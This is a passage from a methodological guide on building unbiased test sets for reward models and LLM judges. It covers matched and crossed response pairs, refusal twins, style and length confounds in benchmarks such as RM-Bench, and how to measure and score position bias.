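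Tone can be handled in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses two instructions, one that makes a response more agreeable to the user and one that removes anything meant to please. For its training data, it takes pairs in which neither response has the feature and adds it to the rejected one. That teaches a model to stop rewarding the feature, but in a test the feature would appear only in rejected responses, so an evaluator that merely disliked flattery would pass. For a matched pair, the builder should apply the same instruction to both responses.

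### One pair from raw to matched

The question in this example comes from Zhang and colleagues: how long a shadow does a 60-metre building cast when the sun is 22° above the horizon? The two answers are invented. The chosen one is right:

```
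## Shadow length

Great question! Use the tangent:

- **Height:** 60 m
- **Angle:** 22°
- **Formula:** length = height / tan(angle)

**Answer:** 60 / 0.404 ≈ **148.5 m**
```

The rejected one multiplies where it should divide:

```
I think you multiply the height by the tangent of the angle, so the shadow is probably 60 × 0.404, or about 24.2 m.
```

The two are almost equally long, so a check on length would pass them. An evaluator could still choose correctly by favouring Markdown, praise or confidence. Stripping the Markdown removes the symbols but leaves the praise, the hedges and six short lines against one. The builder therefore sends both answers through the same rewriter, with instructions to write one paragraph, keep the calculation, and leave out praise and hedging. After a light edit to align the wording, the chosen answer reads:

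```
The tangent of 22° is about 0.404. Dividing the height by the tangent gives the length of the shadow, so it is 60 / 0.404, or about 148.5 m.
```

And the rejected one:

```
The tangent of 22° is about 0.404. Multiplying the height by the tangent gives the length of the shadow, so it is 60 × 0.404, or about 24.2 m.
```

Each cell gives the count for the chosen answer and then for the rejected one:

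| Feature | Raw | Markdown stripped | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, numbers and operators | 25 / 24 | 25 / 24 | 29 / 29 |
| Headers | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| List items | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Bold passages | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lines of text | 6 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Exclamation marks | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Phrases of praise | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Hedges ("I think", "probably") | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
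| Links, emojis, code blocks | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The last step is to confirm that the rejected answer still gives 24.2. If the rewriter has corrected it to 148.5, the builder has to restore the error or drop the pair. The two answers then differ only in the operation and its result, which the test is about. The set also needs questions in which multiplying is right, because otherwise the word "dividing" would be enough to identify the chosen answer.

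### Building refusal pairs

A refusal and an answer can't be matched on everything, because the decision to refuse is the quality being tested. Refusals also tend to look different from answers. Zhang and colleagues found that 8.4% of pairs in RewardBench's Safety section had a list only in the rejected response, while 3.7% had one only in the chosen response. This is probably because harmful answers often give numbered steps and refusals rarely do. An evaluator biased against lists would therefore score slightly higher without detecting any harm.

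The main control is to have refusals on both sides of the label. RewardBench did this with separate subsets, whose authors and refusal wordings differed. A tighter procedure, put together here from the problems described so far, would be:

1. Write prompts in twins that share a topic and most of their wording, one to be refused and one to be answered. For example, one asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the other how to get back into one's own. Leave out borderline requests on which informed people disagree, or label them separately.
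2. Have one model write both the refusal and the answer for every prompt. An ordinary chatbot may decline to write the harmful answers. Low-risk topics, such as fake product reviews, make this less likely. If another model has to write the harmful answers, it should write the other responses too.
3. Use the same instructions for refusing and for answering on both kinds of prompt. Any trace that the instructions leave will then go with refusing or answering and not with the label.
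4. Vary the refusals. Some should be a single stock sentence, some should give a reason, and some should offer a safe alternative, at several lengths and with tones from warm to curt. Each type should appear equally often on harmful and safe prompts. A refusal that doesn't mention the topic can serve both twins word for word.
5. Keep the answers in plain paragraphs where possible, and match their length to the longer refusals in part of the set. Stock refusals will stay shorter than almost any answer, but the difference then favours the chosen response on one twin and the rejected response on the other.
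6. Report the score on harmful prompts and the score on safe prompts separately.

Suppose a test has 300 harmful prompts and 100 safe ones:

| Evaluator | Harmful prompts: picks the refusal | Safe prompts: picks the answer | All 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 79% |

A has a slightly higher combined score, but it also picks the refusal on 65% of safe prompts, only 30 percentage points less often than on harmful ones. For B the difference is 55 points, so B's choice depends much more on what the user asked. Twins also allow a stricter score, which counts a win only when the evaluator gets both prompts right. An evaluator that always or never prefers refusals scores zero on this measure.

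Builders should also break down the results for each direction by type of refusal. This would expose an evaluator that looks balanced only because it prefers detailed refusals to stock ones, a possibility that RewardBench's mix of wordings did not rule out.

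## Crossing style with correctness

Both answers in a matched pair look alike, so a matched set can't show how an evaluator responds when the wrong answer looks better than the right one. A crossed design includes such cases because it pairs every style of chosen response with every style of rejected response.

RM-Bench, the test set that Liu introduced for reward models, does this with three styles: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown. Three versions of the chosen response and three of the rejected one give nine comparisons per prompt:

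| Style of chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The easy average covers pairs in which the chosen response has the richer style, the normal average covers pairs in which both responses have the same style, and the hard average covers pairs in which the rejected response has the richer style. Each average covers three cells, so the overall score is the mean of the three averages. A rule that always picks the richer style would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

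### How each domain gets its wrong answers

For the chat domain, the builders took 519 factual prompts from AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o answer them and then plant an error in each answer. Chatbots tend to resist writing falsehoods, so the instruction for planting errors contained 23 worked examples of corrupted sentences, including one that gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and the altered one was wrong, and the builders dropped the prompt if either check failed. In one surviving pair, the wrong answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.

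The builders made the code and mathematics pairs with the same-model sampling described in the previous section. GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and they used unit tests or reference answers to sort the responses into right and wrong, then kept one of each.

The safety domain has two subsets. For the 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, the chosen response is GPT-4o's ordinary answer, and the rejected one is a refusal GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be overcautious. For the 284 harmful prompts, the chosen response is a GPT-4o refusal, and the rejected one is a harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model.

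GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and formatted, so the originals serve as the Markdown versions. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make the plain versions, then summarised the plain versions to make the concise ones.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, is inconsistent about the size of the set. It gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another, and it reports keeping 529 mathematics items from 447 prompts. The chat set in use almost certainly has 129 prompts, because only that number reproduces the averages *BiasReducer* later published for the same benchmark.

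### What one average hides

Liu tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Four of them show how differently models can arrive at similar averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

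Skywork had the highest average of all, and the 46.6% in the paper's abstract is its score on hard pairs, not an average over several models. Thirteen of the top twenty models scored below 50% on hard pairs.

BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM scores 56 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, while SOLAR scores 12 points higher. A developer who compared only their averages would miss that BTRM tends to favour long, formatted answers and SOLAR tends to favour short, plain ones.

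SOLAR's hard score, the highest in the top twenty, could reflect a preference for short answers rather than resistance to style. Such a preference raises the hard score just as a preference for long answers raises the easy score. SOLAR also averaged only 52.3% on mathematics and 49.6% on code, close to guessing in the domains where correctness is easiest to define.

The way the benchmark scores chat models that have no separate reward output may partly explain the profile. As in RewardBench, their reward depends on a comparison with an earlier version of the model and can fall as responses get longer. When the earlier version is unavailable, the benchmark uses only the model's own probabilities. Liu found that dropping the comparison lowered the average accuracy of four such models by 6 to 14 points. But the scoring method can't fully explain the profile, because Tülu 2 DPO 13B, another chat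 model of this type, has the usual one (86.9%, 66.7% and 37.7%).

Because RM-Bench crosses the same answers in both directions, the averages contain more information than they appear to. Each easy comparison has a mirror image among the hard ones, in which the right and wrong answers trade styles. An evaluator can get both right, both wrong, or only one. Adding up the cases gives two identities:

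easy − hard = (right only when style helps) − (right only when style misleads)

easy + hard − 100% = (right both times) − (wrong both times)

A rule based only on style always gets exactly one of the two right, so it scores zero on the second line, however strong the style preference is. The second line also gives the smallest possible share of mirrored comparisons that the evaluator gets right both times. The largest possible share is the lower of its easy and hard scores.

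| Reward model | Easy minus hard | Right both times |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 42.4 points | 35.6% to 46.6% |
| Nemotron | 24.9 points | 37.1% to 56.1% |
| BTRM | 56.2 points | 25.2% to 34.5% |
| SOLAR | −11.9 points | 26.9% to 57.5% |

Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so even the best of these ranges is modest. BTRM's range lies entirely below Skywork's, although their averages differ by only 5 points. SOLAR's range is too wide to rank it against the others. A builder with the individual results can count the exact share, which would be worth publishing beside the three averages.

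### A newer model before and after a correction

The Gemma 2 9B reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 shows that the usual profile persists in models trained on public preference data. Their paper also describes an attempt to remove it. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors on the easy, normal and hard pairs, then gave more weight to pairs that would improve the hard score at the expense of the easy one. A second version set separate targets for each domain. These are averages over five training runs:

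| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Weighted by difficulty and domain | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The first reweighting cut the gap between easy and hard from 45.2 points to 17.0, although the overall average barely changed. By the second identity, the comparisons that the model got right both times exceeded those it got wrong both times by 30.0 points before the reweighting and 30.2 after. The model lost much of its preference for style but showed no sign of having become better at recognising correct answers.

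With the domain targets, the surplus grew to 34.6 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3. RewardBench 2 is the more independent test because the method used RM-Bench errors to choose the training weights.

Current models can score higher than these figures. Wang and colleagues describe Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs, as the state of the art in robustness on RM-Bench. They themselves used a smaller dataset from an earlier generation.

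### How well the controls hold

The design assumes that the two responses in a normal pair really do have the same style, and that easy and hard pairs really are mirror images. The average lengths in tokens allow a partial check:

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen: concise / detailed / Markdown | Rejected: concise / detailed / Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
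| Safety | 441 | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
| Code | 228 | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

The mathematics and code pairs pass this check. In chat, the detailed rejected responses are 16% longer than the chosen ones, with or without Markdown, perhaps because inserting an error tends to add words. An evaluator that favours length is therefore at a disadvantage even on two of the three kinds of normal chat pair.

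The imbalance also makes the length gap differ between easy and hard chat pairs. When the chosen answer uses Markdown and the rejected one is plain, the chosen answer is only 17 tokens longer on average (423 against 406). When the formats are reversed, the rejected answer is 138 tokens longer (489 against 351). A preference for longer answers therefore hurts an evaluator more on the hard chat pairs than it helps on the easy ones, so a low hard score in chat somewhat overstates the effect of style.

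The rewriting changed content as well as style. GPT-4o was instructed to remove Markdown without altering the content, but the chosen safety responses shrank from 385 tokens to 172, which is more than deleting asterisks and hash signs can explain. In the Schrödinger example, the Markdown version of the correct answer describes the box, the radioactive atom and the poison, and the plain version leaves them out. Because the Markdown versions contain more information, some of the preference for them may be a reasonable preference for fuller answers, although a fuller answer that is wrong should still lose to a correct one.

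Changing the style of an answer can also change its error. In one code problem, the task is to write a function that rounds halves away from zero. The wrong answer in the two detailed versions includes the false claim that Python's built-in rounding function does this. The concise version uses the function without making the claim. An evaluator can catch the false statement in the detailed versions, but has to know how the function behaves to catch the error in the concise one.

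The difference in length between styles also varies by domain. A detailed chat answer is about nine times as long as a concise one, but a detailed code answer is only 25% longer. Because no version is both concise and formatted, the design can't completely separate the effects of length and Markdown. That would require four styles (short and long, each with and without Markdown) and sixteen comparisons per prompt. The Markdown versions are also originals, while the plain ones went through the rewriter once and the concise ones twice.

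The safety domain has a more serious problem. The paper states that the same model wrote both responses, but for the harmful prompts, which make up 64% of the domain, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and a much smaller Llama model wrote the harmful answers. RewardBench's two Refusals subsets have the same confound. Crossing the styles doesn't remove it, because authorship stays tied to the label in all nine cells. The plain and concise versions may be less affected, since GPT-4o rewrote them.

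Refusal wording differs between the subsets too. The instructions for the overcautious refusals supply the opening sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and these refusals are always the rejected response. GPT-4o wrote the refusals that should be preferred without prescribed wording.

Pooling the two subsets can hide a difference in length between refusals and answers. Refusals are the chosen response in one subset and the rejected one in the other, so the difference would partly cancel. For detailed responses, the pooled lengths in the table are 172 and 183 tokens, a gap of 6% of the longer one. If refusals had the same average length in both subsets, and answers did too, those figures would imply about 158 tokens for refusals and 197 for answers, a gap of 19%. For the Markdown versions, the implied gap is 37%. These are rough estimates, because the assumption is probably not exact.

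Scores have the same problem. The official scoring code weights the two subsets by number of prompts, so an evaluator that always picked the refusal would get 64% in the safety domain. Wang and colleagues scored the subsets separately and found that their first reweighting had made scores collapse on the prompts that should get an answer. They traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs. The safety domain also raises the overall average a good deal. Skywork scored 95.7% on safety but averaged 61.5% over the other three domains.

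Crossing controls only for the features that are crossed. Liu reports that one Tülu reward model strongly preferred code without any explanation, and suggests that evaluators may also favour stock phrases such as "think step by step". RM-Bench doesn't control for either preference.

### Does RM-Bench predict how training turns out?

To find out, the builders used four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on a different preference dataset cut to 60,000 examples. Each had a matching policy, trained with the same dataset by reinforcement learning. They compared the reward models' scores on their benchmark with the policies' improvement in mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench scores.

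The abstract calls this correlation strong, but the body of the paper more accurately calls it moderate and not statistically significant. The p-values are consistent with twelve data points, one for each of four models on each of three kinds of task. If those points are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to establish that one benchmark predicts better than the other.

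The real uncertainty is larger, because three results from the same policy are not independent. With only four independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers also chose to use hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that code responses tend to share one style. This is sensible, but a different choice might have given a different correlation.

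Policies also had less style bias on two chat benchmarks when their reward models did better on RM-Bench's opposed chat pairs, and reward models with higher scores were more useful for picking the best of several answers in code and mathematics. The chat comparisons use the same small group of models as before, and Liu cautions that the relationship may not hold for other base models or training methods. The main reason to use RM-Bench is therefore that its pairs separate correctness from style, while the evidence about training is encouraging but limited.

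### Counting only judgments that were right to begin with

A low score on opposed pairs can mean that style misled the evaluator or that it never knew the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried to separate the two with JudgeBiasBench, which covers twelve kinds of bias in both reward models and LLM judges. They started from pairs with human preference labels and tested each evaluator on the original pair and on a version with an added bias. Their measure is

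bias sensitivity rate = (right before and wrong after) / (right before)

For biases such as length, formatting and an authoritative tone, a Gemini model rewrote both responses in each pair, weakening the feature in the chosen response and adding it to the rejected one. A stronger Gemini model then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those on which it agreed with the human label. For length, they kept 291 of 500 pairs.

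Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely on this measure. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 got 83.0% and 83.1% of the original pairs right, but the added biases reversed 11.4% of the first model's correct judgments and 23.3% of the second's.

Counting only one direction has a cost. An evaluator that randomly reversed a tenth of its verdicts would have a rate of 10% without any bias at all. The number of wrong judgments that became right helps to tell the difference:

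| Evaluator | Bias sensitivity rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 437 | 340 | −2.2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 points |

The evidence of bias is overwhelming for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For the Skywork model, the two kinds of reversal are almost equally common, and Zhou and colleagues report a p-value of 0.056 for the difference. Almost half of the Skywork model's 510 wrong judgments became right after an edit that should have made the pairs harder to judge.

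The filter may be partly responsible. It required the stronger Gemini model to agree with the human label on the rewritten pair but not on the original, so the rewritten pairs may have clearer differences in quality. It also discarded any pair on which the added bias misled that model. The set therefore probably underestimates how much these biases affect evaluators with weaknesses similar to that model's.

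JudgeBiasBench has no aligned versions, in which the feature is added to the chosen response. An evaluator that dislikes long answers would therefore look robust to length bias, much as SOLAR looks strong on RM-Bench's hard pairs. A builder could create the aligned versions by reversing the rewriting instructions. A neutral rewrite of both responses would show how many judgments change for reasons unrelated to bias.

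### Long and short reasoning in a multimodal test

Crossing doesn't require rewriting if a large enough pool of responses already contains every combination. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images. They sampled short and long chains of reasoning from several models and checked the final answers. Some items in their test set, M-JudgeBench, pair a correct short response with an incorrect long one, and others do the reverse. The reported accuracies are consistent with 325 pairs of each kind.

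| Judge | Short response correct | Long response correct | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 56.5% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have nearly the same mean, but GPT-4.1 favours the long response far more. Qwen3-VL-4B leans the other way.

Unlike in RM-Bench, the two columns use different underlying answers, so one kind of pair might be harder. That could explain a single judge's gap, but a difference in difficulty should push all judges in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-4B have opposite gaps on the same pairs. Comparing several judges is a useful check whenever the aligned and opposed pairs differ in content.

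The benchmark also has a more extreme test, in which the chosen response gives only a correct final answer and the rejected one gives a full but incorrect chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 got 4.4% of these right and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 23.3%. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards length and structure. But they used questions that none of the models generating responses had reasoned through correctly, so a judge of similar ability often couldn't have known the answer either. A judge may also have good reason to mark down an answer that comes without an explanation. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B scored highest on this test, at 35.5%, even though it is an older and weaker model whose results on most of the other tests are close to guessing. This suggests that the test measures something other than skill at judging.

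### Edited pairs or natural ones?

*BiasReducer* introduced Arena-StyleConflict, a test made entirely of natural responses. It starts from 140,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users and keeps single-turn English conversations without code in which the user clearly preferred one response. In each of the final 1,000 pairs, the rejected response is at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and has at least as much Markdown, so style and preference are opposed.

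The paper tested five reward models on this set and the hard pairs of RM-Bench. The means here give the four domains equal weight, as RM-Bench does. *BiasReducer* weights each domain by its number of prompts, which gives higher means.

| Reward model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | RM-Bench hard mean | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 54.9% | 22.9% |
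| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 46.0% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 44.4% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 37.8% | 20.3% |

The small Skywork model leads on RM-Bench but comes fourth on the natural pairs. InternLM2 scores 31 points below chance on RM-Bench's chat pairs, yet it has the best score on Arena-StyleConflict. The sample is only five models, but the results show that resisting style on edited pairs doesn't guarantee resisting it on natural ones.

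The disagreement arises partly because the tests measure different things. In RM-Bench's chat pairs, the rejected response contains a factual error that annotators have confirmed. In Arena-StyleConflict, the label is one user's vote, and that user may have preferred the shorter answer for its tone, brevity or content.

Choosing pairs by their votes also concentrates mistaken votes. Suppose the longer response is better in 65% of the eligible pairs and 15% of votes are mistakes. Users would then vote for the shorter response in 39.5% of pairs (0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.15), and about a quarter of those votes would be wrong. An evaluator that always recognised the better response would score only about 75% on these pairs. Real error rates are unknown, but the effect will occur in any set that keeps only labels that go against a common pattern.

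Arena-StyleConflict, like the length-controlled test of Kim, Oh and Lee, contains only opposed pairs, so it rewards a preference for short answers. *BiasReducer*'s corrections raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 20.3% to 56.1%, but that gain alone can't show that the model predicts what people like any better. Applying the same selection rule to votes for the longer response would supply the missing aligned pairs at no extra cost. Without them, a builder has to rely on statistical adjustment, such as regression.

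Edited pairs are better for measuring the effect of style, because the same answers appear on both sides of the comparison and the label can be based on a known error. However, the rewriter can change content along with style. Natural pairs contain the errors and styles that evaluators will encounter, but style, author and quality all vary together, and the same answer isn't available in another style. If the two kinds of test disagree, the edited pairs are stronger evidence of the effect of style, and the natural pairs of how the evaluator will behave in use.

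M-JudgeBench's long and short pairs suggest a useful compromise. Builders can sample natural responses from one model, label them with a check that doesn't depend on preference, and collect equal numbers of aligned and opposed pairs. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so builders who use a crossed set of edited responses also need to collect a set of natural pairs and report the two scores separately.

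## Balancing the order in which responses are shown

A test set can include correct and incorrect responses in every style and still give a misleading score if the chosen response always comes first. Order matters only for judges that read both responses in one prompt. It is the easiest feature to balance, but builders still have to decide how many orders to run and how to combine two verdicts on the same pair into one score.

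### How large position bias is now

Peiyi Wang and colleagues documented position bias in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (2023). Lianmin Zheng and colleagues confirmed it the same year in the paper that introduced the MT-Bench question set. Swapping the two responses has since become the most common remedy.

The problem remains. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed 1,120 pairs of answers to three smaller models in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts failed to match:

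| Judge | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |

The judges could also call a tie, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other counts as a change. Some of the changes may be noise, because a judge that samples its answers can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If order had no effect, the two verdicts on a pair would be independent draws from the same three probabilities (one answer wins, the other wins, or they tie). Such draws disagree at most two-thirds of the time, which happens when all three probabilities are equal. Llama's rate is well above that, so order must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates could in principle come from noise alone. A builder can check by running one order twice and counting how many verdicts change.

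Stronger judges are more consistent, but Feng and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed their verdicts in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The same model had written both answers in those cases, so many pairs were probably close to ties. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on these pairs as on pairs written by models of very different strength. People were inconsistent too, on up to 33% of complex comparisons. Test pairs with one clearly wrong response should produce fewer reversals.

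The direction of the reversals shows whether a judge favours a particular position. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for three judges that compared summaries of the same text. The table leaves out pairs on which the verdict stayed the same when the order was switched. Its "other changes" include pairs that a judge called a tie in one order but picked a winner for in the other.

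| Judge | Picked the first summary both times | Picked the second both times | Other changes | Estimated shift in log-odds towards the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −4.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −1.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.22 |

All three judges tend to favour the second summary. The last column doubles the paper's bias parameter to put it on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry formula. These values imply that, if two summaries were equally good and the judge named a winner, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 55%.

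The paper treats DeepSeek V4 Flash as practically free of position bias because the uncertainty range for its bias parameter includes zero. But if the pairs are independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 68 to 38 less than 1% of the time, so the model probably does have a small bias.

The prompt told the judges to answer with a single letter, so the same models may be less biased when they reason before answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias doesn't seem limited to summaries, though. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers from 21 judges in both orders, and they singled out five judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, as sensitive to order.

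*Judging the Judges* tested five judges in 2025 and reached a different conclusion, that their position bias was negligible. Each judge compared 50 pairs of identical responses, and bias was measured as the share of verdicts for the second response minus the share for the first. The difference never exceeded 0.04. But the judges could call a tie, the obvious verdict on two identical texts, so even a biased judge could score near zero.

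Its results on ordinary MT-Bench answers look less reassuring. The paper also ran both orders on these answers and counted any disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie, which added 33 to 69 ties per 400 pairs, depending on the judge. The verdict must therefore have changed with the order on at least 8% to 17% of pairs. A judge can be this sensitive to order without favouring one position overall, if it favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others.

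The judges named here are small models or larger ones from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. A builder testing a new judge should measure its position bias directly, since running both orders provides the data anyway.

### What position bias does to a score

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only one more term to include order. Let *q* be the quality advantage that the judge sees in the chosen response, and *b* its preference for the first position. The probability of a correct verdict is then

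P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + *b*)) when the chosen response comes first

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* − *b*)) when it comes second

Suppose *q* is 1 and *b* is 2 for every pair:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Chosen response always first | 95.3% |
| Chosen response always second | 26.9% |
| Each order half the time | 61.1% |
| Same judge without position bias, any order | 73.1% |

Balancing the order removes the confound. A judge with the same bias that detected no difference in quality (*q* = 0) would score 88.1% if the chosen response always came first, but exactly 50% on a balanced test.

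But balancing doesn't bring the example judge back to 73.1%. Showing the chosen response first adds 22 points to that figure, while showing it second subtracts 46, because a judge that is already right most of the time has little room to gain. Averaged over both orders, the bias lowers the judge's accuracy by 12 points. The loss is smaller on easy pairs. With *q* = 4, the balanced score would be 93.9%, compared with 98.2% without bias.

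Whether a test should count position bias against a judge depends on how people will use the judge. If they show it each pair once, in a random order, 61.1% is its real accuracy. A judge that is less sensitive to quality (*q* = 0.6) but has no position bias would score 64.6% and be the better choice. If they plan to correct for order, 73.1% is closer to the accuracy they can expect.

### Fixed, random or both orders

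A fixed order can bias a comparison of judges even when every judge sees the same order. Always putting the chosen response first raises the scores of judges that favour the first position and lowers the scores of judges that favour the second, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so it can change how the judges rank against each other.

Random order needs only one call per pair. The simplest version tosses a coin for each pair, but coin tosses seldom split a set exactly in half. With 100 pairs, the share of chosen responses in first place typically misses 50% by about 5 points (one standard deviation). In the example, where the two orders differ by 68 points, a 5-point imbalance moves the score by about 3.4 points. A better method is to put exactly half of the chosen responses first, with that half selected at random.

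The split should also be even within each subset, and within the aligned and opposed pairs separately. If the chosen response comes first whenever it is longer and second whenever it is shorter, position is balanced over the whole set, but the longer response always comes first. An evaluator's preference for the first response would then look like a preference for length.

In *Judging the Judges*, a volunteer asked to compare Markdown and plain prose picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, these answers counted as 14 votes for Markdown and 16 for prose. If Markdown had always come first, they would have looked like a unanimous preference for it.

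Judging each pair in both orders balances the order exactly and shows which verdicts depend on it. This takes twice as many calls, and a second verdict on the same pair usually adds less information about average accuracy than a verdict on a new pair. If calls are expensive and pairs are plentiful, a builder can alternate the order across the full set and run both orders on a random sample of a few hundred pairs to measure the bias. More often, a carefully matched pair takes far more work to build than to judge, so it is worth running both orders on every pair.

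### Turning two verdicts into a score

With two verdicts per pair, a builder can average them, require both to be right, or count a disagreement as a tie. Under the third rule, the builder must also decide what a tie is worth. Giving a tie half a point produces the same score as averaging if the judge can't call ties itself, and giving it nothing produces the same score as requiring both verdicts to be right. Some builders may instead drop the pairs on which the verdicts disagree, which produces a different score.

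The table compares the rules for four judges that must pick a winner. It assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent apart from the effects of quality and position.

| Judge | Average | Both right | Disagreements dropped | Pairs left after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first | 50% | 0% | No score | 0% |
| *q* = 1, no position bias | 73.1% | 53.4% | 88.1% | 61% |
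| *q* = 1, *b* = 2 | 61.1% | 25.6% | 88.1% | 29% |

Averaging can't distinguish the coin-flipper from the judge that always picks the first response. Requiring both verdicts to be right separates those two, but the biased judge that does recognise quality then scores 25.6%, almost the same as the coin-flipper. Anyone who reports this stricter score should also state that random guessing scores 25%, because readers are likely to compare the score with 50%.

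Dropping pairs on which a judge's two verdicts disagree is the most misleading rule when the score is reported alone. Both judges with *q* = 1 get 88.1%, far above their accuracy on the full set, because only the pairs they judged consistently remain. In this model, the position bias *b* affects the share of pairs left but not the score, since the position terms cancel when both verdicts agree.

The choice of rule can also make swapping look harmful. *Judging the Judges* advises against swapping on curated benchmarks because it lowered agreement with the labels of LLMBar, the set of instruction-following pairs. In the paper's first version, agreement fell by 2.5 to 7.0 points for all five judges. The paper counted every disagreement between the two orders as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because one response in each pair is better. A judge that got a pair right in one order could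 therefore only keep the point or lose it when the second verdict came in. The drop mostly reflects lost credit for verdicts that depended on order, and is not evidence that the judges did worse.

In MT-Bench, the human labels for 97 of the 400 pairs are ties, so a disagreement can match the label. The same rule raised agreement there for four of the five judges.

A builder can avoid choosing a single rule by publishing how often each combination of verdicts occurs:

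| Judge | Both right | Both wrong | First response both times | Second response both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Always picks the first | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *q* = 1, no position bias | 53.4% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| *q* = 1, *b* = 2 | 25.6% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 1.3% |

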